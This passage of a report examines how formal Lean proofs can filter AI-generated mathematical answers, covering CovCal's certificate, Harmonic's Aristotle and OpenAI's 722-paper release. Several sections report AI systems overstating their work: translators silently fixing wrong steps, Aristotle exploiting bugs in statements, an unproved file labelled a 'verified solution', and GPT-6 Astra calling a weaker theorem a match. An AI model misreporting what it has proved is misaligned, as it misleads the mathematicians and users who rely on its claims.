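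Even when a Lean statement is faithful, the translator may have done much of the reasoning. One problem is to find the 2003rd odd number, and all 32 solutions gave 4005. The Lean statement is "2 · 2003 − 1 = 4005". Lean confirmed the arithmetic, but the rule that the nth odd number is 2n − 1 came from the translator. If the translator had used 2n + 1, Lean would have accepted 4007. A stricter statement would define the sequence and leave the rule to be proved, as the theorem on sums of odd numbers does, but it would be harder to prove.

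### The certificate

An accuracy of 96% on 85 problems does not establish how often the filter will be wrong on new ones, which an operator needs to know. Bourigault and colleagues therefore split their problems into 76 for development, 151 for calibration and 151 for a final test. They wanted to certify that at most 15% of released answers would be wrong, with at most a 5% chance that the certificate was mistaken.

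They used the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934. Suppose the filter releases m answers on the calibration problems, and k of them are wrong. The bound is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors among m answers is exactly 5%. At any higher error rate, that probability is lower.

If the true error rate were 15%, the chance of m right answers in a row would be 0.85^m, which is 5.4% for m = 18 and 4.6% for m = 19. The certificate therefore requires at least 19 released answers when none of them is wrong.

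That calculation is valid only for a single threshold setting that the operator fixed before looking at the calibration results. CovCal has five possible thresholds for each of its three measures, which makes 125 combinations. With so many tries, one combination could look safe by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tries, leaving 0.04% for each:

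```
one preset threshold:     0.85^m ≤ 0.05      needs m ≥ 19
search over 125:          0.85^m ≤ 0.0004    needs m ≥ 49
```

The filter released answers to about 21% of the problems, or about 32 of the 151 calibration problems. Even if all 32 answers were right, the upper bound on the error rate would be 21.7%, which is too high to pass the stricter check. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits, and the filter failed the stricter check every time, so a system that required passing it would have refused every question.

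They also tried choosing the threshold on the development problems and checking it once on the calibration problems, which needs no correction for searching over thresholds. With 32 released answers, the filter can then pass with one error (a bound of 14.0%) but not with two (18.4%). It passed on 12 of the 20 splits. In the original split, the most permissive setting released 35 answers, one of them wrong. The bound was 25.7% with the correction, but it would have been 12.9% if they had chosen that setting in advance.

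Such a certificate applies to the average over many problems. It doesn't show that any particular answer is right, and it holds only if future problems resemble the calibration problems. On 164 harder problems from the AMC and AIME competitions, the most frequent answer was right 40% of the time, and there was a Lean proof for about 11% of the test problems. Neither version of the check passed with a stricter error limit of 10%.

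### A specialized translator

Next, the researchers kept the same solutions but replaced the translator with Goedel-Prover-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. The share of problems with a proof rose from 28% to 79%. The heaviest proved answer was still right 86% of the time. After applying its thresholds, CovCal answered about 48% of the test problems and got about 98% of those right.

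Releasing more answers also made the certificate attainable. At a 48% release rate, the filter releases about 72 answers on the calibration problems, enough to pass the stricter check with one error among them. The filter passed that check on 17 of the 20 splits.

A 32-billion-parameter version of the same model did worse, with proofs for only 64% of the problems. It produced usable statements about as often as the smaller one, but Lean's fixed list of tactics proved fewer of them. Bourigault and colleagues conclude that specialization helps more than size. Alternatively, the larger model may have written fuller statements, which are harder to prove. Only an audit of those statements could distinguish the two explanations, but the 45-item audit covered the original translator.

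### Comparison with a confidence threshold

The table shows averages over the random splits.

| Rule | Problems answered | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer, no refusals | 100% | 91.0% |
| Confidence threshold | 89.4% | 96.9% |
| Any proved answer | 22.0% | 87.7% |
| CovCal, general translator | 20.9% | 93.2% |
| CovCal, specialized translator | about 48% | about 98% |

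The confidence threshold outperforms the formal filter. With the general translator, CovCal answered less than a quarter as many problems as the threshold did, and its error rate on those it answered was more than twice as high. Bourigault and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of their abstract that the confidence threshold has the better risk-coverage curve.

With the specialized translator, CovCal was slightly more accurate than the confidence threshold but still refused about five times as many problems. Per 100 problems, the confidence threshold produces about 11 refusals and 2.8 errors, and CovCal about 52 refusals and 1 error. CovCal is better only if an error is more than about 23 times as bad as a refusal. An operator who is that averse to errors could also raise the confidence threshold, which might make thresholding the better method again.

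CovCal also relies on the model's own confidence. A high formal margin requires most of the 32 solutions to agree, and a rule that used only the margin did exactly as well as the full set of thresholds. Much of CovCal's accuracy may therefore come from the voting rather than the proofs.

The certificate doesn't depend on proofs either, because an operator can calculate the same bound for any rule that answers some questions and refuses others. Passing is easier when the rule gives more answers. For the confidence threshold, the bound on the test problems averaged 6.8%, below the 15% limit.

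The filter provides a formal statement and a proof that a person can inspect, which helps someone who has to justify an answer, provided the statement matches the original problem. The experiment used small models from 2024 and 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how a filter with the best current translators would compare.

### How faithful newer translators are

Some of the extra proofs gained with the specialized translator may support wrong answers. Cornish and colleagues caught four specialized models silently repairing wrong steps, and the one that did so most often was a translator from the same Goedel project, also with 8 billion parameters.

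FaithformBench takes its steps from 1,179 solutions that human experts had marked as error-free. A translator converts each step, and a version altered to be wrong, into Lean. A prover then tries both to prove and to refute each translation. If it refutes the translation of a correct step, the translator introduced an error, and if it proves the translation of a wrong step, the translator removed one. This method does not rely on AI judges to assess the translations, although AI judges did check the altered steps and found that 97.8% were wrong as intended.

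The method misses any mistranslation that has the same truth value as the original step, so the measured failure rates are lower bounds. For example, a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every right step and "0 = 1" for every wrong one would get a perfect score. By this measure, the Goedel model was the best of the four specialized translators overall, because it rarely failed to produce a well-formed statement. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on all four problem sets, mainly because they corrected fewer errors in the steps they translated.

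A filter could use the same trick on live questions by putting a different answer into the formal statement and running the prover again. If "17 = 17" is as easy to prove as "16 = 16", the proof is no evidence that the answer is 16.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured translation faithfulness on 227 university textbook statements, which are harder than school problems. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 points out of 10. An expert reviewed 70 accepted translations from their main system and agreed with 67.

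Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and 45 of these were acceptable. When it could run Lean and read the error messages, 203 compiled and 127 were acceptable. The feedback nearly tripled the number of acceptable translations, but the share of compiled statements that were acceptable fell from 83% to 63%. In the model of the previous section, f rises and g falls. A filter that repairs statements until they compile will therefore answer more questions, but its released error may also rise unless it checks the repaired statements for faithfulness.

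One of the bad translations was of a theorem that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions, and the formal statement is false. A filter using this translation would have refused a correct claim.

The newest models do much better. Also without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94% of the theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96%. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% of all of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own. Two newer models then reviewed the 54 rejected translations that had compiled and found translation errors in only 4.

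These figures are probably somewhat too favorable. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, the review process had missed about one error in six in an earlier trial, and Claude Opus 5.5 took part in reviewing its own work. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training. Even so, the gap between GPT-5.2 and its successors is too large for these weaknesses to explain all of it.

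Checking translations also becomes less useful as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% are correct, and the judge rejects about 11 faithful translations for every unfaithful one. Using the judge is then worthwhile only if errors are much more harmful than refusals.

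*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines two mechanical checks, numerical tests of a statement and a search for trivial or contradictory formulations, much as Zhou and colleagues did with their "False" test. These checks found mistakes that every AI judge in the experiments had missed, including some in the original texts. They work only for statements that a computer can evaluate numerically or that already have a complete proof. Most school problems ask for a number, so they are better suited to such checks than most research theorems.

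## Harmonic's Aristotle on competition mathematics

Bourigault and colleagues' filter had to write its own Lean statements, and most of its failures started at that step. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, solved far harder problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but people at Harmonic wrote the Lean statements by hand. The Olympiad result is therefore mainly a test of proof search. Harmonic also offers Aristotle as an app and as a service for programmers, where errors in translating problems into Lean can occur again.

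In *Aristotle*, the Harmonic Team (2025) counts an Olympiad problem as solved only if the system produces a complete Lean proof without gaps or unsound axioms. Geometry problems go instead to a separate program that works outside Lean, and their solutions must also be machine-verified.

### How informal reasoning guides the search

Aristotle has three parts: a search algorithm for Lean proofs, a language model that plans in ordinary mathematical prose, and a geometry solver.

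The search algorithm tries to fill the gaps in a Lean file. A language model proposes tactics and estimates how promising each position is, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero does with chess moves. The Olympiad version of the model has more than 200 billion parameters. A goal needs only one tactic that works, but a tactic may split the goal into several cases that all need proofs. The algorithm therefore picks the most promising tactic and works first on the case that looks hardest, since proofs of the other cases are useless if that one fails. It can also try to prove a goal's negation, which would rule out that route.

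The search becomes more powerful when the planning part breaks a proof into pieces. The language model writes an informal proof, reorganizes it into a series of lemmas (small intermediate theorems), translates each lemma's statement into Lean, and tries to correct any errors Lean reports. The search algorithm then tries to prove each lemma, and the main proof can use any that succeed. If the main theorem is still unproved, the model gets the list back with the proved lemmas marked. It keeps those and writes new ones, either to take smaller steps or to try another strategy. Between rounds, Harmonic also retrained the search model on that model's own attempts at the problem.

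The informal proofs have gaps, and the translated lemmas contain errors. A badly translated lemma can only waste time, because the final proof must still establish the main theorem, whose statement never changes.

For example, Problem 4 of the Olympiad concerns infinite sequences in which each number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous number. Aristotle's informal proof used "decreasing" in three senses: falling at every step, never rising, and falling at some point. It also had a strictly decreasing sequence eventually becoming constant, which is a contradiction. The Lean proof kept the main idea and corrected the mistake.

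The geometry solver, Yuclid, applies a list of geometric rules to the known facts about a figure and solves equations between its lengths and angles. To save time, it first checks the rules against a numerical diagram and keeps only those that hold there. It solved 17 of a standard set of 30 problems in about 0.4 seconds when given such diagrams.

### Five problems out of six

Aristotle solved Problems 1 to 5, enough for a gold medal that year. Neither Aristotle nor the other AI systems that reached gold level solved Problem 6, which was about covering a grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible. Aristotle's coverage was therefore five of six problems, or 83%, on a very small sample.

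In *Harmonic*, a forum thread for Lean users that Meiburg (2025) started, Joseph Myers asked whether Aristotle had received the problems in "easy mode", with the answers already in the statements. Problem 3, for example, defines a class of functions and asks for the smallest constant c such that f(n) is at most cn for every function f in the class. Human contestants had to discover that c is 4, but Aristotle's prover received a theorem that already included this value.

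Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied that a separate system had proposed the answers and passed on nothing else. According to the Harmonic Team's report, this system was a language model with access to mathematical programming tools, and people wrote the six formal statements but did no other formalization. So only the prover worked in easy mode, not Aristotle as a whole. A wrong proposal, such as c = 3, would only have led to a refusal.

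If a problem's statement leaves the answer blank, the prover can fill it in by restating the question. For a problem that asks for the smallest number with some property, Lean will accept "the smallest number with that property". Achim posted the statement of Problem 6 at Myers's request. It left the answer blank, so it is unclear whether Aristotle failed to find the answer or failed to prove it.

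Myers also asked why Harmonic had written its own statements. He believed the IMO had been ready to supply Lean versions, but the AI companies had all wanted the problems in English. Shared Lean statements would have made the formal systems easier to compare, and no company would have had to translate the problems itself.

Other users examined the proofs. The proof of Problem 3 and both proofs of Problem 4 used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a compiled program and accepts its result, so anyone relying on them has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Harmonic's proofs used the tactic only for minor steps, such as confirming in Problem 3 that the exponent of 2 in 8 is 3. Kim Morrison checked these uses and found them correct, and Achim said the company could switch the tactic off with little loss of performance.

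Myers still considered a proof that needs this kind of review an informal solution, along with any geometry solution that depends on reading facts off a diagram. By that standard, Problems 1 and 5 had formally verified solutions when Harmonic published them, but the status of the other three is doubtful. Bhavik Mehta also noticed that the theorems in the solution files did not match those in the separate statement files. Nobody in the thread reported a wrong solution, but a filter should catch both the extra axiom and the mismatch automatically, as the comparator tool does.

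### What verification cost

OpenAI and Google DeepMind used systems that wrote solutions to the same Olympiad problems in natural language, and human judges marked them. According to Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, each earned 35 of 42 points and solved the same five problems as Aristotle. Requiring a formal proof therefore did not reduce coverage on this exam.

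In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl points out that people had to rewrite the questions for the formal systems, which then still needed days. But nobody had to read the proofs to know that they were valid, which saved real work because the proof of Problem 1 runs to 96,000 characters. Six problems are too few to show how much labor and time formal verification takes in general, and the IMO's president said the organization could not validate the companies' methods or the computing power they used.

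Formal systems had improved quickly. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, together solved four of the six problems with formal proofs, reaching silver-medal level. By 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover had also reached gold level with formal solutions. Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and repairs it until it passes Lean's checks, whereas Aristotle builds a proof one step at a time.

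The Olympiad has since become too easy to separate the best systems. Chen reports that RedNote's language model was the first AI to get a perfect score, in July 2026. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) also reports perfect scores for Huawei and, in an investor's test, for four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot.

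Formal provers have moved on to open problems, especially those of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In January 2026, Aristotle and GPT-5.2 Pro together produced a Lean proof that resolved problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates the proof back into ordinary mathematics and describes 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. Backlist's paper summary, *AlphaProof Nexus solves open Erdős problems*, reports that AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, has solved nine Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

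The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdos* consists of 68 Erdős problems stated in Lean and accepts only a formal proof or disproof. Bloom chose them as the most difficult and interesting of the problems still open in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, he estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber. That suggests low coverage on questions this hard.

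The loss of coverage also depends on how many solutions are ever formalized. Bloom's site had 576 resolved problems by October 17, 2026, and Jason Willems (2026) counts Lean solutions for 313 of them. Harmonic's rule would exclude the other 263, some of which may have solutions that nobody has tried to formalize.

### The promise of hallucination-free answers

When Harmonic launched its app in July 2025, it described Aristotle as the only AI model "built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". In an interview quoted in Dataconomy's *Harmonic's new AI aims to solve math without errors* (2025), Achim limited the guarantee to "the domains that Aristotle supports", meaning quantitative reasoning. On its product page, *The AI agent that proves software correct*, Harmonic writes, "Every output backed by a machine-checked proof."

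The app accepts a photo of a problem and displays a solution in English next to the Lean code that verifies it. Lean checks only the code, not the English explanation or whether the theorem matches the problem in the photo. Verification therefore rules out wrong answers only if the translation between English and Lean is faithful. At the Olympiad, people had handled the translation.

The supported domains also have no clear boundary. Aristotle's informal mode tries to formalize whatever a user types, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence* asked it to prove that "All is Love". No formal statement is faithful to that sentence, so any proof would be of a different claim.

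Kudryashov (2025), a Harmonic staff member, warns programmers in *Discussion thread for Aristotle API* that Aristotle will exploit bugs in their formal statements. A very short proof of a difficult theorem may mean that Aristotle has found a contradiction in the assumptions.

Siddhartha Gadgil described a subtler case in the same thread. He wanted a theorem that guarantees an exact zero of a function near a point where the function is almost zero. ChatGPT wrote an informal proof, and after a day and a half Aristotle returned a Lean version that compiled. But the theorem had an extra assumption that restricted it to spaces of equal dimension, which made it useless for Gadgil's purpose. Alex Best of Harmonic replied that ChatGPT's proof had confused left and right inverses, so it was valid only with this assumption. Aristotle had thus caught an error but proved a different theorem from the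 one Gadgil wanted. A later run dropped the assumption but proved only that a certain sequence converges, not that its limit is a zero.

### Refusals

Neither the product page nor Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, which announced the app, explains what the app does when it finds no proof. In November 2025, a user of the programmers' service posted a file that had come with an automatic email describing it as "your verified solution". In the file, the comment "Aristotle failed to find a proof" appeared above each of two theorems, and each still had `sorry` in place of a proof.

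By January 2026, Aristotle gave a clearer message when a request ran out of time or computing power. A user quotes it in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, a thread that Sharpe (2026) opened. It says that the request has reached its budget, that any partial progress is in the file, and that the user can resubmit the file to continue. This is more useful than a bare refusal, since the proved lemmas may help. But it also means that some outputs lack a complete proof, contrary to the promise on the product page. The user has to look for a remaining `sorry`, and Gadgil complained that Lean's warning about it was easy to miss among the others.

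Harmonic has published no refusal rate for the app or the service. The closest figures come from tests that supply the formal statements. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports results on VERINA, a set of small programs with specifications. *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art*, a page from the competitor Logical Intelligence, gives Aristotle's scores on two harder sets.

| Test | Statements | Settled by Aristotle | Unsettled |
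|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| VERINA (small programs) | 189 | 183 | 3% |
| VeriSoftBench (real-world software) | 100 | 69 | 31% |
| Lean-eval (advanced mathematics) | 60 | 27 | 55% |

The VERINA figure includes 23 disproofs, so a filter that releases a program only with a proof of correctness would have released 160 of the 189, or 85%. The Lean-eval problems are deliberately hard. According to Lean's leaderboard page, its organizers hoped that the models available at launch would be unable to solve most of them.

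These numbers are weak evidence of how well the app works, because its users ask their own questions and depend on its translations. Myers had asked Harmonic to commit to listing the open problems Aristotle had tried and failed to solve if it ever solved one. Achim answered several of Myers's questions but did not address this request.

### Erdős problem 124

On November 30, 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) relayed the news that Aristotle had proved an open Erdős problem "all by itself". Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was correct. Bloom did so within hours. The proof was valid, but Erdős had asked the question in two versions, and Aristotle had proved the easier one.

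The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of certain bases, with each base using each of its powers at most once. The bases d must all be at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1) must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

In the easier version, the powers start at d⁰ = 1. The powers of all the bases can be put in one list in increasing order, which for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of terms from such a list if the list starts with 1 and each later term is at most 1 more than the sum of the terms before it.

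To check this condition, let a be any term in the list. For each base d, the powers that come before a are 1, d, d² and so on, up to the last one before some power dᵐ that is at least a. Their sum is

```
(dᵐ − 1) / (d − 1)  ≥  (a − 1) / (d − 1)
```

Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the earlier terms of all the bases together add up to at least a − 1, as the criterion requires.

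The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. It excludes the smallest powers, including 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. The list no longer starts with 1, so this argument fails. Bloom rated the easier version, which had appeared in two fairly obscure collections in 1997, as competition-level and doubted that anyone had seriously worked on it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that nobody had noticed the consequence until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave the problem to Aristotle.

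Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the wording on Bloom's website, and Bloom's assessment supports this. The mismatch was between that wording and the 1996 conjecture, so finding it required knowledge of the earlier paper, and comparing the Lean code with the website's wording would not have revealed it.

It is unclear which version Erdős had in mind in 1997. Bloom speculated that he meant the harder one but wrote it down incorrectly. Bloom also noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which suggests that its authors had overlooked it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, so Bloom's work on the site already included working out the most sensible version of each.

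## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased AI model. Thomas Bloom had needed only hours to compare Aristotle's theorem with the question Erdős had asked, but he had just one theorem to check. Only some of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, so the release can be used to see what a filter requiring formal verification would hold back.

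OpenAI had been stricter on August 1, when all ten results it released had Lean proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* offered Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more later.

### What a strict filter would have held back

Published figures for the share of the release with Lean code include about a third, in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and around 45%, in Kevin Buzzard's November post on Xena. The figures probably differ because they count different things. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's notes as giving Lean code for roughly 42% of the headline results, which would be about 156 of the 372 problems. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts Lean projects for 173 of the 722 papers, or 24%. One problem can have several papers, and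 *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of part of the release, gives a single Lean badge to all the papers on a problem.

Buzzard also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which is 40% of the release if each belongs to a different paper. The share may be somewhat lower, since some projects have more than one main theorem. A strict filter would also have excluded about 38 of the 290, because their Lean code covers something other than the paper's main theorem, such as an intermediate result.

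| | Papers | Share of release |
|---|---|---|
| Published by OpenAI | 722 | 100% |
| With Lean code | 290 | 40% |
| With Lean code for the main theorem | about 252 | 35% |
| Refused by a strict filter | about 470 | 65% |
| Withdrawn by November 12 | 3 | 0.4% |

These shares leave out the problems that the model failed to solve. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Counting each problem as a query, OpenAI released answers to about 9% of them, and would have released answers to about 4% if it had required Lean code. Some of the released answers are partial. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and has solved special cases of another 27%.

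OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None had Lean code, so the filter would have stopped all three. Buzzard's November 12 post still gives a count of three retractions.

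If only 3 of the 470 refused papers were wrong, publishing a wrong paper would have to be more than about 157 times as bad as withholding a paper to justify refusing them all. But the real number of errors is probably higher, because mathematicians have had little time to read the papers. OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs. If all 14 were among the refused papers and counted as wrong, the threshold would fall to about 28.

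The three withdrawals are weak evidence that papers with Lean code are more reliable. All three had the same cause, and about 60% of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error was likely to occur in that group by chance.

They do show how an error can spread through papers that build on one another. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. An error can't spread unnoticed this way in Lean, because a proof must either include proofs of the earlier results or list them as assumptions, which a filter can detect.

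A paper refused on October 6 could still have been released later, once its proof had been formalized. Anthropic needed 11 days in September to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Quanta Magazine reports that by November it could do it in 30 hours. If formalization keeps getting faster, a filter would mostly delay correct results of this kind rather than suppress them.

### What to ask about an AI-written Lean proof

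In his post on Xena, Buzzard recommends a series of questions to ask before relying on any AI-written Lean repository. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. This is easy to answer for his misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which doesn't exclude zero, because the statement is two lines long and a mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake.

OpenAI's paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, proves the conjecture without restrictions, but the main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, suspects a similar mismatch in the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which connects geometric shapes with a kind of higher-dimensional algebra. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code always covered the main result. A filter that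 checks whole papers would refuse the paper on Lech's conjecture, while one that checks individual theorems could release Corollary 5.4, as long as it didn't present the corollary as the full conjecture.

A short statement is easy to check only if its definitions are trustworthy. One of OpenAI's most important results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which makes an error in the statement unlikely.

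The Hodge conjecture, with its 10,000 lines of supporting code, and the classification of finite simple groups are at the other extreme. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification places each one in a known family or among 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The start-up Axiom Math has formalized the proof, but Mathlib lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement relies on an AI-generated library. The statement's file imports over 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

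He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the library had defined one of the sporadic groups incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would then be false and have no proof. But this reasoning would not reveal every mistake. If the list contained an extra group, every finite simple group would still be on it, and the theorem would remain provable. The argument also fails for statements that become easier to prove when they are stated incorrectly.

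Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He succeeded after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also recommends running such code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in principle delete files.

Whether a proof compiles also depends on the version of Lean. *Studying proof data with proof theory* moved several collections of proofs to one common version of Lean and Mathlib. After the move, 67% of the solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems and 11% of those to Putnam competition problems no longer compiled, although the theorems were still true. Anyone who publishes a Lean proof therefore needs to record which versions of Lean and Mathlib it was written for.

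Lean code can compile and still have a gap. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a project to formalize a theorem about sets of numbers with no three evenly spaced members. The Lean version of Lemma 7 matched the paper, and its proof looked finished, but it relied indirectly on a result that contained a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can list everything a proof assumes, including assumptions in the results it relies on. For a complete proof, the list normally contains at most the three standard axioms that Mathlib uses.

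The kernel can have bugs too, but Lean's developers quickly fixed the serious one from July 2026. Buzzard writes that for many of OpenAI's papers, nobody has yet run all his tests, although he has no reason to expect failures.

### The Navier-Stokes dispute

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In a separate release, OpenAI published a written proof, along with Lean code, that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object that the Lean proof does not follow the written one and therefore gives no assurance that the written argument is correct.

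They show how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument that compiled, Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Someone who knew only that the code compiled might conclude that the original proof was correct.

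A system that keeps revising a proof until Lean accepts it will tend to repair mistakes in this way. This helped Aristotle at the Olympiad, where it turned a flawed informal argument about sequences into a correct formal proof. Such repairs help establish whether a theorem is true, but they can mislead readers who want to know whether the written argument is valid.

One of the mismatches in the Navier-Stokes proof is in Lemma 8.6, which solves an auxiliary equation for a smooth function F of two variables. The written lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version uses m + 5, so it is a slightly weaker result:

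```
written proof:  size of m derivatives of the solution ≤ constant × size of m + 4 derivatives of F
Lean proof:     size of m derivatives of the solution ≤ constant × size of m + 5 derivatives of F
```

Both arguments split F into waves of different frequencies k and add up their contributions to the solution. Solving the equation can enlarge a contribution by a factor of about 1 + |k|, while each extra derivative of F guarantees a reduction by about the same factor. The contributions therefore shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ with four extra derivatives and like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ with five. In two dimensions, the sum is finite if the exponent is greater than 2, so both versions hold, and the mismatch, though real, doesn't reveal an error in the paper.

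The other main example is a bound involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean proof uses different inequalities and reaches a different bound, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two hard to compare. When they directed Astra to the relevant passages and asked about discrepancies, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. If a filter releases only a theorem and its Lean proof, a mismatch between the Lean proof and the accompanying paper can't make the theorem false. But if the filter releases the whole paper with a "verified" label, readers may assume that every lemma has been verified. Another mathematician could then cite the stronger bound in Lemma 8.6, which the corresponding Lean theorem does not establish.

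A filter could check the lemmas separately. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) points out that the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 is visible from the two statements alone. Comparing the arguments would be much harder, but that comparison matters less if every lemma has a faithful statement and its own Lean proof. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that works through a paper result by result. In one paper by its developers, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired. Neither was a main result, so a filter that checked only the main theorems would have missed both. According to Quanta Magazine, Axiom reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while it formalized the classification of finite simple groups.

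Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no algorithm can solve. The difficulty comes from ambiguity. A sentence can presuppose that something exists, and whether the sentence has a faithful translation may depend on whether that thing exists. For example, a text might say, "Let n be the smallest positive x for which this equation has a solution in whole numbers." If the equation has no such solution, n refers to nothing. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution. The paper shows that other ambiguities can be even harder to resolve.

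Like Rice's theorem about software, this result shows that no method works in every case. It doesn't show that ordinary mathematical texts are hard to translate, and a filter can refuse any text whose meaning it can't determine. A translator can also often avoid deciding whether something exists. It can write, "There is a smallest such x, and it has the following property," and leave the prover to establish both parts. If the prover can't, the filter refuses the answer instead of releasing a wrong one.

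Some mathematicians would want more than a proof of the right theorem. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He argues that mathematicians gain understanding by doubting a proof and testing it themselves, and he objects to treating problems as solved on the day a company announces solutions. The mismatches matter to a reader who wants to learn from a proof, because that reader needs the written version to be right.

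### Automatic checks of research statements

Shen and colleagues looked for unfaithful statements in OpenAI's release. One paper proves that a certain kind of two-dimensional shape exists, but the Lean theorem doesn't require the shape to be two-dimensional, so it is a weaker result. OpenAI disclosed this in its notes. GPT-6 Astra had access to the whole project but still reported that the theorem matched its informal description. It had concentrated on the details of the proof.

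The theorem alone doesn't help a reader, because it consists of a name and a reference to a definition elsewhere. Shen and colleagues built a tool that starts from the theorem, follows every definition that affects its meaning, and leaves out the proofs. For this theorem, it kept 24 of the project's 4,550 declarations. A person can read that many, but still has to notice that a condition is missing. The review of 201 main theorems was preliminary and relied mostly on the descriptions in the Lean files, which nobody had independently checked against the papers.

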